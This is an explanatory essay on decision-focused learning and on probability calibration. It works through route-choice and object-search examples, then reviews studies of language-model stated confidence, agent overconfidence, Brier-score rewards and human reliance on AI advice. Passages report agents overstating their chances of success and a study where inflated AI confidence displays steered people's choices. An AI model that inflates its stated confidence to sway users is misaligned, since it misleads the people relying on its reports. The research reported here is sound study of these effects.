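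Without that symmetry, the SPO+ loss can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose B is 5 minutes faster than A on 60% of days and 20 minutes slower on the rest, and nobody can tell the days apart in advance. B is then 5 minutes slower on average, and least squares would predict this. The SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that B is 2.5 minutes faster, so the driver takes the wrong route. Travel times are often lopsided like this, because a jam adds more time than a clear road saves.

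*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) later bounded how much avoidable decision loss can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. "Calibration" in the title refers to a relation between these two losses, not to whether predictions match frequencies.

### Three minutes for a half-hour drive

Suppose route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 40. Predictions of 3 and 4 minutes send the driver along the right route, but the driver arrives 27 minutes later than expected. Decision loss depends only on which route looks best, so multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change it. The predictions still show correctly that B takes a third longer than A, but the driver can't use them to work out when to leave to catch a train.

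The SPO+ loss penalises predictions that are much too small, but not predictions of 300 and 400. In this example, it penalises the gap only when the gap is below a minimum.

The scale matters when the planner compares its predictions with a time or distance it already knows. If a tram always takes 20 minutes, a driver who trusts the predicted 3 and 4 minutes will stay in the car and lose 10 minutes. Training that included such choices would penalise the shrunken times. Stein's planner already knows the distances through mapped space. These limit how far its estimated distances can grow or shrink together, but they do not keep its likelihoods accurate.

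### A straight line through a curve

Estimates can also lose their meaning because the model is too simple for the data. Suppose route A always takes 20 minutes, while route B takes 10 + x² minutes, where x is the traffic level from 1 to 5. The model can only estimate B's time as a straight-line function of x. The table compares the least-squares line, 6x + 3, with two other lines.

| Traffic level x | True time for B | 6x + 3 | 6x + 1 | 100x − 350 |
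|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 7 | −250 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 13 | −150 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 | 19 | −50 |
| 4 | 26 | 27 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 150 |
| Right choices | | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average error | | 0 | −2 | −71 |
| Mean squared error | | 2.8 | 6.8 | 22,716 |

The least-squares line has the smallest squared error of any straight line, but at x = 3 it predicts 21 minutes for B, so the driver takes A, which is a minute slower. A driver who uses the line 6x + 1 always takes the right route, although it underestimates B by 2 minutes on average.

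No straight line can avoid this conflict. To give the correct choice at x = 3, a line must predict less than 20 minutes there. A straight line's average over the five traffic levels equals its value at the middle level, x = 3, so its average prediction is also below 20, while the true average is 21. Any line that gives the correct choice at every level must therefore underestimate B by more than a minute on average. If the model could include x², it could learn 10 + x² exactly and the conflict would disappear.

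The useful error can also be pessimistic. If route A took 10 minutes, B would never be the better choice, but the least-squares line would predict 9 minutes for B at x = 1. Raising the whole line by just over a minute would correct that choice, but it would also make B look slower, on average, than it is.

Both 6x + 1 and 100x − 350 have zero decision loss and zero SPO+ loss, so neither loss rules out a predicted journey of minus 250 minutes. Elmachtoub and Grigas, who describe their method as making "better" wrong predictions, found the same thing in an example with two routes, one feature and 20 data points. Their lines did not remotely fit the data but led to the right choice every time. Any pair of lines would have led to the same choices if they crossed at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9 and the right route had the lower line on each side.

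### When the decision needs another number

Liu's result about true averages does not cover every kind of cost. For example, a shop might pay 3 for each newspaper and lose 10 each time a customer finds none left. Unsold papers are worthless, and daily demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With these costs, the shop should order enough to meet demand on (10 − 3)/10, or 70%, of days, so it does best to order 70 papers even though average demand is 50.

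If the shop orders whatever its model predicts, decision-focused training will push the prediction towards 70. That figure is correct if it is labelled "enough for 70% of days", but 20 too high if it is labelled "expected demand". The number can differ from the average even if the model is perfect, because the decision requires a different summary of the same distribution. Liu adds that in some problems with several products, no single forecast for each product leads to the best order, so the model has to estimate the whole distribution.

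Decision-focused methods can also affect which data an engineer collects. Liu recommends concentrating on cases near the point where the choice changes. If route A takes 20 minutes and route B takes somewhere between 30 and 50, the driver should take A either way, so more measurements of B would improve the prediction but not the decision. An engineer who stops measuring B saves money, but anyone who later asks how long B takes gets a rough answer.

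### When the gain appears

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested their method, SPO+, on a simulated grid of 5 × 5 junctions. The model had to predict the costs of 40 roads from five features. The costs followed a polynomial whose degree ranged from 1, which a linear model can fit, to 8, which it fits badly. At degrees 1 and 2, linear models trained with SPO+ and with least squares performed about equally, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally gave the best routes. A random forest, a more flexible model, matched SPO+ when it had 5,000 training examples, even though it was trained only to predict accurately.

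Liu explains this pattern by whether the model can represent the truth. If it can't, decision-focused training puts the unavoidable errors where they do least harm. If it can, this advantage disappears, and decision-focused training can learn more slowly because it discards information. For example, suppose a driver rightly avoids a route that was predicted to take 35 minutes but takes 50. The error didn't make the driver worse off, so decision loss ignores it, whereas least squares would use it to improve the model.

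Tang and Khalil (2022), in *PyEPO*, measured both decision quality and prediction error. On a similar grid, with costs of degree 4 and either 100 or 1,000 training examples, their charts show that SPO+ could reach low decision loss, especially with the larger training set, but its mean squared error was higher. Another method, PFYL, had much higher prediction errors than SPO+. It learns only from the best route in each example, as Stein's robot learns from its oracle's choices, and does not need the true costs. That probably explains why the scale of its predictions drifted further from that of the true costs.

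Tang and Khalil traced the extra error of both methods mainly to shifts in scale. When they added a penalty for prediction error to the training, the mean squared error fell to about the level of ordinary linear regression and the decision loss hardly changed. This makes sense if scale was the main problem, because correcting the scale does not make the decisions worse. The penalty would work less well for route B, where a heavy enough one would bring back the least-squares line and its wrong choice at x = 3. Even predictions as accurate as those of linear regression may still be inaccurate, because a linear model cannot fit costs of degree 4.

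A two-step method that spent ten minutes searching for the best kind of model did well on both measures, although it did not beat SPO+ or PFYL on decisions with 1,000 examples. In another test, neural networks had to find the easiest path across terrain maps from the video game Warcraft. The two-step method found routes about as good as those from SPO+ and PFYL, so training for decisions helped little in that test.

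### Are the predictions easier to understand?

Shariatmadar, Yorke-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Decision Focused Learning under Imprecise Uncertainty*, list interpretability as an advantage of decision-focused learning. They argue that it lets people see more clearly how predictions influence decisions, which matters in fields where someone has to answer for the outcome, such as healthcare and finance. They cite earlier work for this claim but do not test it. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) claims more narrowly that linear models trained on the SPO loss give interpretable results because the relationship between predictions and decisions is simple.

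Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, warn that training a model for good decisions can make its predictions lose their physical meaning, especially when data are limited. They plotted several models' predictions for a shortest-path problem. The predictions of a model trained on squared error had a spread similar to that of the true costs, while those of three decision-focused methods, including SPO+, deviated significantly from the true costs.

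The lines for route B support part of the first claim. B becomes slower than A when x passes √10, or about 3.16. The decision-focused line, 6x + 1, puts the switch at 3.17, while the least-squares line puts it at 2.83. Someone who wants to know when to change routes therefore learns more from the decision-focused line, and can easily see how the switch point follows from it.

But 100x − 350 is just as easy to read, and anyone who took it literally would conclude that each step up in traffic adds 100 minutes to the journey. The real increase is between 3 and 9 minutes. A simple model lets people follow how it makes a choice, as Stein's explanations do, but its coefficients may not describe the roads.

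The evidence for lost meaning has limits too. A matching spread does not show that individual predictions are right, since a model that gave every trip the time of some other trip would match the spread perfectly. The damage also varies in how easy it is to repair. With a few recorded journeys, an engineer could discover that 3 and 4 minutes should be 30 and 40 and multiply every prediction by ten, and the driver would still take the same route. The bias in 6x + 1 is harder to remove. Adding the missing 2 minutes makes the predictions right on average, but it also raises the one at x = 3 from 19 to 21 and sends the driver back to the slower route. (Yang and colleagues propose a way to limit such drift during training, which a later section takes up.)

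## What do probabilities stated by a language model mean to a planner or a user?

Stein's planner needs a network trained on many buildings to estimate its likelihoods. A robot looking for a wallet in a home can get them from a language model instead, because the model's training text often mentions where people keep things. *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (Paudel, Khanal and colleagues, 2026), which Stein co-authored, describes such a system. The robot has a map of the home and knows where the containers are, including open surfaces such as beds and countertops, but not what is in them. For each container, the program prompts the language model for the probability that the object is there.

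The answer becomes the success likelihood P_S in a simpler version of the subgoal equation. The expected cost of searching container a first is

Q(a) = D(a) + R(a) + (1 − P_S(a)) × Q(next container).

D(a) is the distance to the container and R(a) is the cost of searching it, which the simulations set to zero. The last term is the cost of carrying on if the object isn't there. The planner compares up to eight containers at a time, chosen for high likelihoods and short distances.

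### Shorter searches

Paudel and colleagues tested the robot in 150 simulated homes, with two language models and three versions of the prompt that asks for the probability. Two versions described the home and gave an example, and the third contained only the question. For comparison, they also had the language model choose the next container directly, using a prompt that included distances between rooms, and ran an optimistic robot that treated every container as a possible location and went to the nearest.

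| How the robot chose | Average distance, GPT-5 Mini | Average distance, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, detailed prompt A | 242.38 | 224.70 |
| Planner, detailed prompt B | 252.14 | 215.59 |
| Planner, minimal prompt | 263.94 | 266.20 |
| Language model chose directly | 274.94 | 233.41 |
| Nearest container first, no language model | 354.34 | 354.34 |

The best planner travelled 11.8% less than direct choice with GPT-5 Mini and 7.6% less with Gemini. At its best, it travelled 39.2% less than the optimistic robot. The prompt mattered a lot, and with Gemini and the minimal prompt, the planner travelled 14% farther than when Gemini chose directly. The planner helped most with Llama 3.2, a small, weak model. When Llama chose directly, the robot averaged 806.38, more than twice as far as going to the nearest container. With the planner, it averaged between 281 and 313.

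In a real apartment with nine containers, a robot using GPT-5 searched for five objects. It travelled an average of 15.1 metres with the planner and the minimal prompt, and 21.3 metres when the language model chose its actions directly. Five searches is a small sample, and the search for the wallet alone accounts for almost half of the difference.

The optimistic robot behaves roughly as if every container were equally likely to hold the object. The large improvement from using the language models' ratings is therefore good evidence that the ratings distinguish likely places from unlikely ones, but it does not show that objects are in 30% of the containers rated 30%.

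The robot can also learn which prompt and language model to use, with the same combination of replay and a UCB rule that Paudel and Stein used to choose navigation policies. It selects by distance travelled, so the accuracy of the probabilities matters only if it affects the route. Paudel and colleagues report distances, regret and the cost of querying the models, but no measure of calibration. The simulator stores the contents of every container, so they could have compared the probabilities with the actual contents without running more searches.

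Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments*, also take probabilities from a language model, such as the chance that a coffee cup is next to the milk. They report up to 35% fewer navigation steps, 32% fewer detections and 63% fewer collisions than comparison methods, but these figures, too, measure how well the search performed rather than how accurate the probabilities were.

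### The counter and the dresser

Suppose a robot has two places left to look for a wallet. The kitchen counter has a likelihood of 0.3 and takes 6 metres to search, and the dresser has a likelihood of 0.1 and takes 3 metres. Assume that these costs are the same in either order and that the containers are independent. The average distances are

counter first: 6 + (1 − 0.3) × 3 = 8.1 metres

dresser first: 3 + (1 − 0.1) × 6 = 8.4 metres.

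For any two containers with costs c and likelihoods p, searching a before b is better when

c_a + (1 − p_a) × c_b < c_b + (1 − p_b) × c_a,

which simplifies to c_a / p_a < c_b / p_b. If both searches fail, the robot is in the same position whichever it tried first, so the rest of the search doesn't affect the comparison. The same argument applies to any two neighbours in a longer list, so the best order runs from the lowest ratio of cost to probability to the highest. The counter's ratio is 20 and the dresser's is 30.

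Doubling both likelihoods, to 0.6 and 0.2, halves the ratios to 10 and 15. The robot still searches the counter first and takes the same route. But the calculated chance of finding the wallet in at least one of the two places rises from 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The owner, who is deciding whether to cancel a bank card, would be told that the robot will probably find the wallet when it probably won't. If one prompt produced the first pair of likelihoods and another the second, selecting prompts by distance travelled could not distinguish them.

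In a real home, the distance to a container depends on where the robot is, so inflated likelihoods can sometimes change the route. Suppose a robot in a hallway has a shelf 4 metres to its left and a desk 10 metres to its right, and the true likelihoods of finding the object there are 0.1 and 0.4. Trying the shelf first averages 4 + 0.9 × 14 = 16.6 metres, and trying the desk first averages 18.4. With both likelihoods doubled, the planner estimates 15.2 and 12.8 metres, so the robot goes to the desk first and walks 1.8 metres farther than necessary on average. Selecting prompts by the distance walked would penalise a prompt that caused this, but it would not detect one that inflated both likelihoods by a third, because the robot would still go to the shelf first.

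The system also doesn't require the likelihoods to be consistent with each other. If the language model rated nine containers at 30% each, the expected number holding the object would be 2.7, which is impossible for a single wallet. Paudel and colleagues deliberately leave the ratings unadjusted because a home may contain several of an object or none, which is reasonable for cups. But if a wallet is certainly somewhere in the home, each failed search should raise the chances of the remaining places. If the counter had a 0.3 chance and turns out to be empty, the dresser's chance should rise from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14, and all the others should rise by the same factor. The planner's equation leaves them unchanged. With fixed costs the search order is still right, but an owner who asks about the dresser late in the search gets a figure that is too low.

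### Confidence stated to people

Many people get probabilities directly from a language model, without a planner, by asking it how sure it is of an answer. The "90%" it gives is generated text, like the answer itself. The model also computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. Researchers use these token probabilities as another measure of confidence, and they often differ from the stated figure.

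Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the fraction correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For the 300 corridors in the first section, the gaps were 8, 19 and 25 points, so the error is 0.17. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Doubling the ratings of the counter and the dresser would not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings.

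In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult software tasks to agents built on three leading models of the time. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the first agent's chance of success.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
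|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after reading the solution | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but left forecasts at least 20 points too high. The forecasts were also poor at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 after the agents had read the solution. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's forecasts to fit the results, its calibration error fell to 0.01. Because the original forecasts barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones, most of the rescaled ones were probably close to 35%, which is accurate on average but not much help in deciding which solutions to check.

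During the work, Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell at least as much on the tasks Claude went on to solve, so a falling forecast was not a useful warning of failure. With only 100 tasks, and as few as 22 successes, small differences between the models could be due to chance, but the overconfidence is too large for that.

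*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. On longer tasks, the models gave a new forecast after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different tasks, models and forecasting methods, so a user cannot assume that a model's errors in one setting will carry over to another.

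Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably improve the calibration of its stated confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are generally overconfident and become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in claims about climate and health, and found that longer reasoning consistently worsened calibration. Models that could search for evidence reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for reasoning alone, which suggests that a lack of information limited the models more than a lack of reasoning time.

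### Rewarding the answer and the number

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes responses like the correct ones more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right gets a higher average reward by guessing than by answering "I don't know". The reward is the same whatever confidence the model states.

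Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the reward. For an answer with stated confidence q,

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states exactly p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, so the model should still give the likelier answer. Stating 80% for the 60% answer lowers the reward by 0.04, the same penalty for exaggeration as in the first section.

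The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong with 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules would cause the same problem even with the correctness term. For example, the logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalty. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

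Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
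| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. In a separate experiment on mathematics, accuracy was 72.9% without the score and 72.7% with it, while calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still 0.21, which is large enough to mislead a user.

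The model trained on correct answers only was evidently stating something close to 100% for almost everything. A model that always states 100% has a calibration error of 0.37 if it is right 63% of the time, and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50 in both tests. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's mainly because its answers had improved.

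### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems and did find lower accuracy with Damani's method. On the 2024 AIME competition set, accuracy was 40.0% after training only on correct answers and 32.8% with Damani's method, but the set has just 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Across all five sets, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.5%, while the calibration error fell from 0.372 to 0.139. The model trained only on correct answers reached 60.4% when it did not have to state its confidence, so much of the lost accuracy in this comparison may come from asking for a number at all.

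They also give a theoretical reason why training for accuracy can conflict with training for calibration. If a model is overconfident and its more confident responses tend to be correct, a training step that makes correct responses more likely also raises its confidence, while calibration requires its confidence to fall. This is compatible with Damani's result that the best possible model under the combined reward is both accurate and calibrated, because the two goals can still require opposite changes during training towards that model.

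Ma and colleagues therefore split the reward, applying correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens and calibration only to the stated confidence tokens. This gave 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. When they removed the split, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error rose to 0.258. The two parts still share the network's weights, so the split reduces the interference but does not rule it out.

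Studies disagree about whether the conflict between accuracy and calibration is avoidable. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing the weight on the Brier score trades one against the other without consistently improving both. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to written numbers, because models use only a handful of values in practice, and reports that reading out confidence differently improved both accuracy and calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps written numbers but first trains the model to use a wider range of them, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

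The evidence on training with human approval is less direct. Such training could reward overstatement if people prefer answers that sound sure. Damani and colleagues did not test such training, but they cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that models trained on human feedback state confidence that is better calibrated than their token probabilities. Because that finding compares two numbers from the same model, it does not show whether the training made stated confidence better or worse calibrated.

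For an agent, the useful probability is usually the chance that the whole task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks to state this chance at every step, and scored each estimate against the final outcome. Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. The agent learned to recognise tasks that it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Each version came from a single training run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

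In a related test on recorded episodes, Hathidara compared several scoring rules and found similar AUROC values, 0.864 for the Brier score and 0.839 for the absolute difference. The absolute difference rewards exaggerated estimates, and AUROC can miss this exaggeration because it depends only on the order of the estimates. The similar values therefore don't show that the absolute difference is safe to use.

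### A by-product or a useful error?

A model trained only on correct answers can be overconfident because nothing in its training corrects the probabilities it states. This is different from the inflation Stein suspected, in which a planner performs better because its estimates are too high. To show that kind of inflation in a language model, a researcher would have to find that the system does worse when its probabilities are corrected and everything else stays the same.

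The clearest evidence on decisions suggests that inflated probabilities can make a model's choices worse. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to earn about nothing.

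The closest example of inflated numbers improving behaviour involves token probabilities. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for being certain of the tokens they wrote, without checking any answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 76.2% to 82.3%. Rewarding only correct formatting raised it to just 77.4%, so better formatting does not explain most of the gain.

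Training could make a language model more accurate but also overconfident. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and on similar questions A is right in 60% of cases and B in 40%. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If training makes it always answer A, its accuracy rises to 60%, but its token probability for A rises to 100%, which is 40 points too high. A program could reach the same accuracy without inflating the probability by keeping the original probabilities and always picking the likelier answer.

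Prabhudesai and colleagues did not test whether the probabilities that models state to users became inflated. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that rewarding certainty helps only if the model's confidence already tends to be higher when its answers are correct, and that such rewards can eventually make the model overconfident and worsen its reasoning.

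None of these experiments shows that a planner does better because a language model's stated probabilities are too high. This could be happening in the object-search system, because the robot keeps whichever prompt gives the shortest searches, whatever the reason. But Paudel and colleagues did not compare the same ratings with and without a correction, so the search distances they measured can't show whether any inflation helped.

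## What do people do with a number that is not calibrated?

An inflated probability can lead a reader to make a worse decision, and can do so again if someone later reuses it for a different decision. People who discover the inflation may also stop trusting the system, even where it is right. But inflation can also help, because a person may ignore advice that doesn't sound sure enough, whereas a planner multiplies by the stated probability regardless of where it came from.

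### Advice that sounds surer than it is

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people advice on four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 two-choice questions. Participants moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were, then saw the AI's advice as a marker on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated over the four tasks together, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

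In the first round, with 246 people, participants moved the pointer only about half the time, although the advice was better than they were.

| Task | People before advice | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

Anyone who had simply copied the advice would have beaten these averages on every task. The researchers therefore trained two small neural networks on the records, one to predict whether a person would move the pointer and one to predict how far. They used these to find the displayed confidence that should produce the best final answers. If the AI's original confidence in its answer is p, the display shows

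1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β)), where L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the percentages don't change. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and the display never shows less than 73%. The fitted curve had a large β, so even weak advice looked fairly certain, though the recommended answer stayed the same.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each task in the United States and randomly showed them either the original or the altered confidence figures. The altered figures improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. Across both countries, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

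One mechanism that Vodrahalli and colleagues analyse is that people overvalue their own judgement. Suppose a woman follows advice only if its displayed confidence is more than 10 points above her own. On questions where she is 70% sure, and right 70% of the time, she ignores advice that is right 78% of the time if the display shows 78%. If the display shows 85%, she follows the advice and her accuracy rises to 78%. The false number offsets her bias, much as an inflated likelihood can offset an overstated penalty for failure in a planner. But if the advice is right only 60% of the time and the display still shows 85%, her accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

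The result therefore depends on the advice being better than the person. In a further test with 100 people on the painting task, one display put the marker near the end of the scale for every painting, which removed all information about which advice was doubtful. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this display, 28.5 with the fitted curve and 19.0 with the original confidence. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the first two figures are effectively equal. When the advice is right 90% of the time and people are right about 70% of the time, almost anything that makes them follow it more will help.

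Participants had also heard that the advice was about 80% accurate, but it was actually 90% accurate on paintings and 87% on cities. The gains were largest on those two tasks, so the altered confidence may partly have made up for the low accuracy figure participants were given.

The participants also ended up more confident in the correct answers, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the measure rewards exaggeration, as the absolute-difference score in the first section does. It adds the pointer's distance from the middle when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. If the ends of the scale count as 1, somebody who is right 80% of the time scores 0.36 on average by placing the pointer at 80% confidence and 0.60 by placing it at the end.

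Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users, and say that the method is not suitable for practical use. They also point out that finding the best alteration requires knowing how often the advice is right. An engineer who inflates a number for the reader's benefit therefore needs a calibrated number first. If training has inflated a planner's likelihoods, the engineer may not have one.

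### Ten points too high or too low

A later experiment found the opposite effect on accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. An AI advised three groups of 42 people and was right 70% of the time in each, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photos without feedback, each person classified 30 more, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice.

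| Average confidence shown | Advice followed | Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | Disuse rate (rejecting correct advice) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

(The three middle columns evidently count different sets of answers, so they are useful for comparing groups but don't add up across a row.)

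When the AI was overconfident by ten points, people's accuracy fell by 4.7 points, or between one and two photos in 30. It fell slightly more when the AI was underconfident. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right, and the three groups' ratings of their trust in the AI did not differ significantly.

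In both studies, people followed the advice more when it was shown with higher confidence. The difference in accuracy probably comes from how good the advice was compared with people's own judgement. Without help, people classified 65.1% of Li's photos correctly, so always copying the AI, which was right 70% of the time, would have gained them only about 5 points. The group shown calibrated confidence gained 11.9 points, which would put it at about 77%, above the AI alone. Those people must have been choosing fairly well when to follow the advice, and the extra confidence led others to follow it when it was wrong. In Vodrahalli's painting task, always copying the advice would have gained people 26 points, so they had little to lose by following it too often. The two studies also differed in their displays and in how they changed the confidence, so comparing them does not test this explanation.

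It suggests that the same inflated figure might help a visitor who knows nothing about the building, by getting them to follow the robot more often, but could harm a caretaker who knows which classrooms have a back door.

### After a warning

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people and told each group whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also marked each of the ten practice answers as right or wrong and reported the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

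| Average confidence shown | Advice followed: without warning, with warning | Gain in accuracy: without, with | Trust in the AI's predictions: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5%, 44.9% | 6.5, 7.0 points | 4.99, 4.42 |
| 70% | 57.0%, 58.8% | 11.9, 12.5 points | 5.17, 5.01 |
| 80% | 69.6%, 46.1% | 7.2, 8.0 points | 5.22, 4.42 |

People trusted the overconfident AI's predictions less, although these were still right 70% of the time. The misuse rate in the overconfident group fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but the disuse rate rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy was not significantly different. An ideal reader would instead have subtracted 10 points from each confidence figure and done as well as the group with calibrated confidence.

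Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to the AI and take overconfidence as arrogance. The wording of the warning may also have lowered trust. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have read 80% as 60%. Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so we can't tell which lowered trust. The people with and without a warning also took part in separate experiments.

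Of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to measuring how much trust people lose after discovering the problem, but its participants learned of the problem before the main task and had lost nothing because of it. A manager who finds out after a trolley has got stuck may react more strongly. *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts* (Stavrova and Evans, 2019) cites earlier research in which confidence counted against advisers whose accuracy was low.

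### Lights and voices

The people with calibrated confidence did best in Li's experiments, but calibration does not guarantee good joint decisions. The theorem from the first section, that nobody can do better than take a calibrated prediction at face value, applies to a reader who has only the prediction, and a person standing next to the robot usually knows something else.

Suppose the robot's camera can detect light under a door, and the person can hear voices behind it. The figures below are invented.

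| Door | Usually | Lead through | Robot's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and silent | a store cupboard | 10 of 100 | 40% |
| Dark, with voices | a hallway | 70 of 100 | 40% |
| Lit and silent | a corridor with windows | 85 of 100 | 60% |
| Lit, with voices | a meeting room | 35 of 100 | 60% |

The robot's ratings are perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 dark doors lead through and 120 of the 200 lit ones do. The person is also right to take voices as a good sign, because 105 of the 200 doors with voices lead through, compared with 95 of the 200 silent ones. If a door is worth trying when it has more than a 50% chance of leading through, the best rule is to try dark doors with voices and lit doors without them. This gives the right choice at 310 of the 400 doors.

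No sensible-looking rule includes dark doors with voices but excludes lit doors with voices. Someone who tries a dark door because of the voices will surely also try a lit door with voices, where the robot's rating is higher, even though that is probably a meeting room. If a person never becomes less willing to try a door as either sign improves, the best they can do is try every door except the dark, silent ones, which gives 280 right choices.

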